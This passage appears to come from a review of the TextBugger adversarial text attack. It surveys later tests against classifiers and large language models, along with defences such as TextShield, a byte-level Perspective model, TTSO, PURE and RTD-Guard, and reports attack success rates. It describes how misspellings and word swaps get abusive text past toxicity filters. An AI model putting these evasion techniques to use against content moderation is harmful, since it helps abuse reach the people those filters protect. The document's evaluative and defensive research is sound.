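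### Was TextBugger the best of the attacks?

Wang and colleagues concluded that TextBugger was "the most effective and valid attack method" of those they tested. They based this on its curated success rate and on how well the annotators agreed about the surviving texts.

TextBugger had the highest mean curated rate over the five tasks, at 7.9%, followed by T3 at 6.0%. But T3 did better than TextBugger on SST-2 and QNLI, and TextFooler did slightly better than TextBugger on SST-2, with 8.97%. Annotators agreed most on TextBugger's texts in four tasks, but on QNLI they agreed more on those from BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

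Bo Li co-wrote both the TextBugger and AdvGLUE papers, which is a reason to check the verdict against the numbers. But Li also co-wrote T3, TextBugger's closest rival, so the connection doesn't favour TextBugger over T3.

TextBugger probably did better partly because Wang and colleagues left out its fifth bug, which replaces words. On SST-2, the annotators agreed on a different label for 0.5% of TextBugger's successful texts, compared with 5.4% for TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. Most readers still recognise a misspelt "awful", but a near-synonym can shift the meaning. If the fifth bug had been included, TextBugger's rate might have been closer to TextFooler's.

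### How newer models coped

BERT and its successors break an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from a fixed list, rather than giving every such word the same "unknown" vector. A misspelled word becomes an unusual series of pieces, which may keep some evidence of the original word. AdvGLUE's test set has 933 texts with typing errors, and the models tested on them differed widely in how many they labelled correctly.

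| Model | Average accuracy on the typing-error texts |
|---|---|
| BERT | 31.96% |
| ELECTRA | 45.12% |
| RoBERTa | 57.19% |
| ALBERT | 67.61% |
| T5 | 67.94% |
| DeBERTa | 74.87% |

All six are the large or extra-large versions. The gap between BERT and DeBERTa is partly due to Wang and colleagues keeping only texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa models. This put new copies of those two at a disadvantage, even though they were trained separately. ELECTRA did not have this disadvantage and still scored below RoBERTa.

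The texts are also fixed, so DeBERTa's 74.87% gives no guarantee against a fresh attack aimed at DeBERTa itself.

Wang and colleagues also tested training methods meant to make models sturdier. With SMART, BERT scored 31.04% on the typing errors and RoBERTa scored 58.03%, almost the same as without it. Two other methods, FreeLB and InfoBERT, lowered RoBERTa's score slightly. FreeLB may not have helped here because it trains a model on small shifts in its word vectors, while a misspelling replaces the pieces of a word altogether.

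### Training against fresh attacks

Training on misspellings works better, though less well than the original TextBugger experiments suggested. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 SST-2 sentences and used TextAttack to generate new adversarial texts with DeepWordBug as the model changed. They then attacked the finished model with DeepWordBug.

The training raised accuracy under attack from 23.5% to 44.7%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 77.3% to 73.2%. The attack's success rate fell from about 70% to 39%. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the one Li and colleagues reported for their LSTM, possibly from tests on old adversarial texts. The model and the attack were different, so the comparison is only rough.

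### TextShield

Four of TextBugger's five authors also built a defence with colleagues from Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) is designed for classifiers that detect abusive and pornographic posts in Chinese.

Correcting disguised words is harder in Chinese than in English. Written Chinese has no spaces between words and more than 50,000 characters, many of which look or sound alike. A user can disguise a banned word with a similar-looking character, a character with the same pronunciation, or Latin letters that spell out the sound.

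TextShield handles a post in three stages:

1. A translation model turns the disguised text into ordinary Chinese. The researchers trained it on two million pairs of altered and original texts for each task.
2. The system gives each character three vectors, for its meaning, its appearance and its sound. A small image network computes the second from a picture of the character. The third comes from Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters.
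3. The classifier combines the three kinds of vector and labels the text.

The last two stages can compensate when the translation model fails to repair a word. If a user replaces a character with one that sounds the same, the meaning vector changes but the sound vector does not.

To test the defence, the researchers gave TextBugger six new bugs suited to Chinese, based on real users' tricks. They allowed at most four changes per text and gave the attacker access to the output of the classifier with its defence in place. The table shows the results for a convolutional network that detects abuse.

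| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 86.0% |
| Existing spelling correctors (two tested) | 83.0% and 78.6% |
| Appearance and sound vectors only | 62.2% |
| Translation only | 37.5% |
| Full TextShield | 21.9% |

The full defence left the network's accuracy on ordinary posts unchanged at 88%. The same kind of attack had success rates from 81.4% to 93.8% against services from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, about as high as against the unprotected networks.

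Attacking the whole system was a clearly better test of a defence than those in the TextBugger paper. The researchers also gave the protected network texts that had fooled the unprotected one, and only 8.8% still worked. New attacks on the whole system succeeded two and a half times as often.

It is still unclear how well the system handles new kinds of disguise. The researchers used the same six kinds of bug to make the training pairs and to attack the finished system, so the translation model had already been trained on the attacker's methods. In a more reassuring test on 2,000 abusive posts that real users had disguised, the unprotected network recognised fewer than half of them and the protected one more than 90%. However, over 98% of the real disguises they examined fitted the six types, so even this test contained few new ones.

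TextShield also worked in English, without the sound vectors. On Rotten Tomatoes snippets, it cut TextBugger's success rate from 88.0% to 26.5% against the convolutional network and from 78.2% to 28.5% against an LSTM. The researchers did not test white-box attacks, and they found that TextShield remained weak against some altered Pinyin spellings, such as those with a dot inside a syllable.

### Cleaning up English text

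The English test had no comparison with a spelling corrector, but Le and colleagues tested one on toxic, hateful and bullying comments. Their version of TextBugger succeeded on 72% to 94% of texts against BERT and RoBERTa. After they stripped accents, replaced look-alike characters and ran a neural spelling corrector, Neuspell, the attack still succeeded 66.3% of the time on average. The spelling corrector lowered the rate by 14.7 points, far less than Microsoft's checker had in the original tests.

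Le and colleagues were promoting a rival attack that collects misspellings from real comments, and they argued that many of TextBugger's misspellings look artificial. They generated every misspelling TextBugger could make of five common insults and found that at least 50 Reddit users had written 51.6% of them. For a list of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of the misspellings appeared in 34 million news comments.

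These counts include every possible misspelling, whether or not the attack would choose it, and readers can understand many misspellings they have never seen. The counts are therefore better evidence that TextBugger's typing errors look unusual than that they are unreadable. Le and colleagues do give examples of errors that obscure the meaning, such as changing "dumb" to "dub", which is a different word.

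### A new model for Perspective

Another approach is a classifier with no fixed list of words or word pieces. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described one for the toxicity service that TextBugger had attacked. The model processes text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. An ordinary English letter is one byte, so "idi0t" and "idiot" share four of their five bytes.

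The model learns how to group the bytes. At each position $i$, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and a small scoring network gives each block a weight. With $X_{b,i}$ as the vector of the block of size $b$ and $P_{b,i}$ as its weight, the combined vector is

$$\hat{X}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{4} P_{b,i}\,X_{b,i}$$

The weights at each position add up to 1. The model then shortens the sequence by half to save time and passes it to a standard language network.

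Lees and colleagues tested how well the model coped with disguised text, using English comments from news sites. They listed substitutes for every letter, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and replaced each letter with a set probability, from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. The new model matched the others approximately on clean text and beat them at every level of disguise. The others included the previous Perspective model and a version of BERT. All of the models got worse as the disguise increased.

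The researchers then trained the new model further on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. This brought its AUC back to 86.0, its level on clean text. AUC here is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. With the same training, mT5-small, a comparison model that uses word pieces, recovered to 84.5, about two points below its own clean score.

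This test is harder than TextBugger in that it disguises most of the text. At a rate of 30%, a five-letter word has an 83% chance of at least one change, while TextBugger usually changes a few words. But its replacements are random, which makes it easier than an attack that searches for changes that fool the model. That search had made a large difference in the original white-box experiments. Lees and colleagues say they did not intend their test to represent realistic attacks.

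On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw began using a larger version of the model for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Polish. English stayed on the older system, with the new model available only through an experimental setting. Lees and colleagues designed their model to handle disguised spelling in general. They did not test either version against TextBugger or cite the TextBugger paper, and how often TextBugger would succeed against the model is unknown.

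## Tests on large language models and use as a baseline, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, a company could classify text without training a classifier, by describing the task to a large language model and asking for a label. *DECODINGTRUST* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of two such models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on altered texts. Bo Li of the TextBugger team was a co-author.

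### AdvGLUE++

TextBugger needs a confidence value for each label, but a chat model answers in words. Wang and colleagues got round this with open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read. In place of a classifier's confidence $F_y(x)$, they used the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after reading the instructions and the text:

$$F_y(x) = P(y \mid \text{instructions}, x)$$

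DecodingTrust (2023) ran TextBugger and four other attacks from AdvGLUE against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three open models derived from Meta's LLaMA. It then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting texts, called AdvGLUE++. The study did not run TextBugger against the OpenAI models directly, so its figures for them are transfer rates.

The table gives TextBugger's success rates in percent. MNLI-mm is a version of MNLI with texts from other kinds of source.

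| Task | Alpaca texts, GPT-4 | Alpaca texts, GPT-3.5 | Vicuna texts, GPT-4 | Vicuna texts, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9.40 | 15.14 | 9.11 | 15.10 |
| MNLI | 22.29 | 29.52 | 34.38 | 59.38 |
| MNLI-mm | 22.35 | 34.71 | 38.46 | 76.92 |
| RTE | 35.05 | 35.05 | 51.64 | 50.00 |
| QNLI | 28.53 | 28.53 | 41.43 | 43.33 |
| QQP | 51.02 | 52.38 | 29.50 | 29.50 |
| Average | 28.10 | 32.55 | 34.09 | 45.71 |

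These rates overstate TextBugger's effect because the paper defines the success rate as 100% minus the model's accuracy on the altered texts, which includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. GPT-4 misclassified 5.6% of unaltered SST-2 sentences, and GPT-3.5 misclassified 11.4%. If the altered sentences were originally no harder than the rest, TextBugger added only about four percentage points to each model's error rate on that task.

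Some of the samples also seem to have been very small. The two MNLI-mm figures for Vicuna, 38.46% and 76.92%, match 5/13 and 10/13 to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers had 13 texts or a small multiple of 13. The 76.92% figure, the highest in the table, may come from only ten wrong answers.

TextBugger was on average the weakest of the five attacks with the Alpaca and Vicuna texts. With the StableVicuna texts it came third, and its success rate on SST-2 rose to 43.89% for GPT-4 and 57.78% for GPT-3.5. StableVicuna is only a further-trained version of Vicuna, so the rise from 9% to 44% for GPT-4 shows that transfer results can depend heavily on the stand-in model.

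A separate experiment in the same paper used ordinary misspellings and extra spaces that were not chosen to fool a model. On the 872 SST-2 sentences, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.38% to 93.81%, a difference of five sentences, and GPT-3.5's fell from 88.65% to 87.39%. A search for harmful errors could still have lowered accuracy much more, as it did with the classifiers of 2018.

### Tests on newer models

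A newer language model did much worse when attacked directly. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5, a 2024 model from Alibaba, to classify SST-2 sentences, and TextBugger cut its accuracy from 93.47% to 34.71%. In the same study, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 model, from 92.09% to 30.37%, leaving it about four points below Qwen2.5.

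The contrast with GPT-4 has several possible causes. GPT-4 is far more capable than the Qwen2.5 models that researchers can easily train themselves, and it was given instructions instead of extra training on the task. It was also tested on texts made to fool another model, while TextBugger could try each change on Qwen2.5 and keep the ones that worked. The GPT-4 figures therefore don't measure how well it would resist a direct attack.

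Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attacked three chat models directly, using synonyms rather than TextBugger. Shouling Ji co-wrote both the *LBA* and TextBugger papers. On short film reviews, the synonym method changed the answers of LLaMA 2 in 89.58% of cases, Vicuna in 96.61% and a model they call GPT-4o in 71.68%. They list the last model as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20", which resembles OpenAI's names for text-to-speech models, so it is unclear which model they tested.

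To succeed against GPT-4o, the method also had to change the reviews heavily. It replaced 19.78% of the words on average, and the mean similarity between original and altered reviews was 0.79, just below TextBugger's similarity threshold.

Unlike classifiers, programming assistants produce code rather than a label. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) altered the instructions, code and comments given to models such as Llama 3 and CodeLlama. Changes to words did the most damage and changes to whole sentences the least, while changes to characters had mixed effects.

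None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in them is the March 2025 variant of GPT-4o, and the newest tested with TextBugger itself is Qwen2.5.

### TextBugger as a yardstick

Most recent papers that use TextBugger run it for comparison in a study of something else, usually a new defence or attack. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compared eight defences on six datasets. On the four datasets for classifying single texts or pairs of texts, they attacked every model with TextFooler and TextBugger, using the default settings in TextAttack. TextAttack's TextBugger recipe differs in several ways from the 2018 original.

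The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa-base in percent. MR contains short film reviews. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SciTail, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. TTSO is one of the defences.

| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | TextBugger, with TTSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.22 | 8.57 | 39.65 | 65.84 |
| MR | 90.71 | 9.94 | 34.24 | 56.75 |
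| MRPC | 87.94 | 2.96 | 9.86 | 54.38 |
| SciTail | 95.53 | 47.04 | 33.82 | 50.05 |

TextFooler was the stronger attack on three of the four datasets, and TextBugger was stronger on the fourth, SciTail. TextFooler also made more queries, averaging 97 per text on SST-2, compared with 44 for TextBugger.

TTSO cut TextBugger's success rate on SST-2 from 58.36% to 31.17%. It works on the step that turns a model's raw score $z_i$ for each label into a confidence $p_i$:

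$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. TTSO sets it to 10 during training, which evens out the confidences and, according to Wang and Lin, stops the model from becoming overconfident.

But TTSO could also produce good scores by hiding the information that the attack needs. Suppose a model has two labels and a gap of 4 between their raw scores. At a temperature of 1, its confidence is 98.2%. A model trained at a temperature of 10 needs a gap of 40 to reach the same confidence during training. If it then runs at a temperature of 1, that gap gives a confidence so close to 100% that a computer at ordinary precision stores it as exactly 1. Deleting a word may then leave the stored confidence unchanged, in which case TextBugger has no basis for ranking the words.

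Wang and Lin cite earlier work on this danger but credit TTSO with avoiding it. They report no attack adapted to the defence, such as one that divides the raw scores by 10 before ranking the words. The average number of queries rose from 44 to 110 with TTSO, which could mean that the attacker was trying words in a poor order or that the model had become harder to fool. Until someone runs an adapted attack, 31.17% is best read as the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

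The researchers' variant, TTSO++, did slightly better, with 66.23% accuracy under TextBugger. It adds half the prediction's entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, to the temperature. With two labels, entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature can only rise from 10 to about 10.35. The gain over TTSO is seven of the 1,821 test sentences and could easily be chance.

### Removing the main direction

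Wang, Xiao and colleagues proposed a defence named PURE that changes the model's word vectors instead of its confidences. A model such as BERT produces one vector for each piece of the text. PURE stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, finds the single direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of their content, and subtracts it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

The researchers reason that an attack exploits the few directions that dominate the vectors, so a more even spread across directions should leave fewer weak spots to exploit. PURE does not need adversarial texts for training.

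On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy from 30.37% to 47.17% under TextBugger and from 6.32% to 30.37% under TextFooler, while accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 92.09% to 90.88%. With Qwen2.5, the standard version of PURE left accuracy under TextBugger almost unchanged (34.71% to 34.27%), but removing three directions raised it to 39.81%. The researchers suggest that in larger generative models the effect of an attack is spread over several directions.

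The two 2025 papers share two authors, Yang Wang and Chenghua Lin, and both test an undefended BERT against TextAttack's version of TextBugger on the same SST-2 sentences. One reports 28.08% accuracy and the other 30.37%. Results from two training runs of the same model can therefore differ by more than two points, a larger difference than many of those between defences.

### Attacks that see only labels

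Attacks that do not use confidence values have improved greatly. Guo and colleagues compared five of them on BERT with TextBugger and TextFooler, two older attacks that need confidence values and were given them. Each attack had a fixed number of queries per text.

| Dataset | Queries allowed | TextBugger's success rate | TextFooler's | Label-only attacks' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short reviews) | 50 | 32.57% | 13.69% | 90.66% |
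| MR | 150 | 63.28% | 73.24% | 94.61% |
| IMDB (long reviews) | 400 | 44.78% | 40.30% | 87.31% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 76.12% | 75.00% | 93.28% |

The label-only attacks succeeded far more often than TextBugger despite having less information. They all have the same success rate because they all start by replacing random words with synonyms until the label changes. They then use their remaining queries to make the text more like the original. TextBugger starts with the original text and adds one change at a time, so it fails if it runs out of queries before the label changes.

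TextBugger's altered texts were closer to the originals than those of LBA, the method Guo and colleagues proposed. With 50 queries on MR, their mean similarity was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for LBA. This comparison somewhat favours TextBugger, because each average covers only successful attacks and TextBugger succeeded mainly on the easier texts. TextBugger also added more grammatical errors, as expected from an attack that misspells words.

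TextBugger did better than TextFooler with few queries on all four datasets in the study. This supports the original paper's emphasis on efficiency, at least compared with another attack from the same period.

### Should researchers still use it?

In the PURE paper, Wang and colleagues keep TextBugger because it is well established and TextAttack offers few attacks published after 2021. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, leave it out, arguing that spell-checkers often catch character-level attacks, in which they include TextBugger, and that word replacements are the main practical threat.

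RTD-Guard detects altered texts using ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a sentence. It hides the five most suspicious word pieces and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes sharply. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts, it caught at least 96% of the altered texts in every test. All the tests used texts altered by word replacement.

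Zhu and colleagues did not test a spell-checker, and earlier results only partly support their argument. Spelling correction stopped most of TextBugger's attacks on film reviews in 2018, but most attacks on abusive comments survived it in Le and colleagues' later tests. RTD-Guard may not handle misspellings either, because ELECTRA splits a misspelled word into several pieces, and two or three such words could use up all five pieces the detector is allowed to hide.

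Results for DNE, a defence that trains a model on mixtures of synonyms, give the strongest reason to keep a misspelling attack in evaluations. In the PURE paper's tests on SST-2, DNE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.32% to 10.94% but lowered it under TextBugger from 30.37% to 24.11%. Part of the drop came from worse performance on unaltered sentences, but TextBugger's success rate also rose, from 67.02% to 72.20%. A study that tested DNE only with synonym attacks would have found only the improvement.

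The case for using TextBugger in particular as a baseline is weaker. TextAttack's lack of newer attacks only makes TextBugger a convenient choice, and the label-only results show that a model that withstands TextBugger may still be fooled by a newer attack. TextAttack's recipe also mixes misspellings with replaced words, so readers can't tell from a single score which of the two a defence has stopped.

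The newer attacks are not better in every way. When Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label the sentiment of reviews altered by LBA, they correctly labelled 90.6% of the IMDB texts but only 70.4% of the short MR texts. For four rival label-only attacks, the figure on MR was between 62.8% and 67.5%. In one restaurant review, LBA had changed "top notch" to "top buttocks". In the 2018 user study, people correctly labelled 94.9% of TextBugger's texts, although those were mostly longer and came from other datasets. For now, a developer would learn more from a study that uses TextBugger, a synonym attack and a recent label-only attack than from one that uses any of them alone.

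### The original targets

Jigsaw is closing Perspective, its standalone toxicity service, at the end of 2026, and cites falling demand for such a service as one reason. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool.

Jigsaw's earlier updates to the model had already changed its scores considerably. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Such a shift could change an attack's success rate even if the service had become no better at recognising misspelled words.

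Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that people can keep studying Perspective. But the archive can't support a new TextBugger attack, because the attack needs scores for altered texts that it generates as it runs.

They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. The comments in the 2018 experiment were up to 200 words long, or roughly 1,000 characters. If the limit already applied then, changes in the second half of a long comment could not have affected its score.

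A new test on any of the 2018 services still running would show how well its current model resists TextBugger, but could not confirm or refute the original figures.
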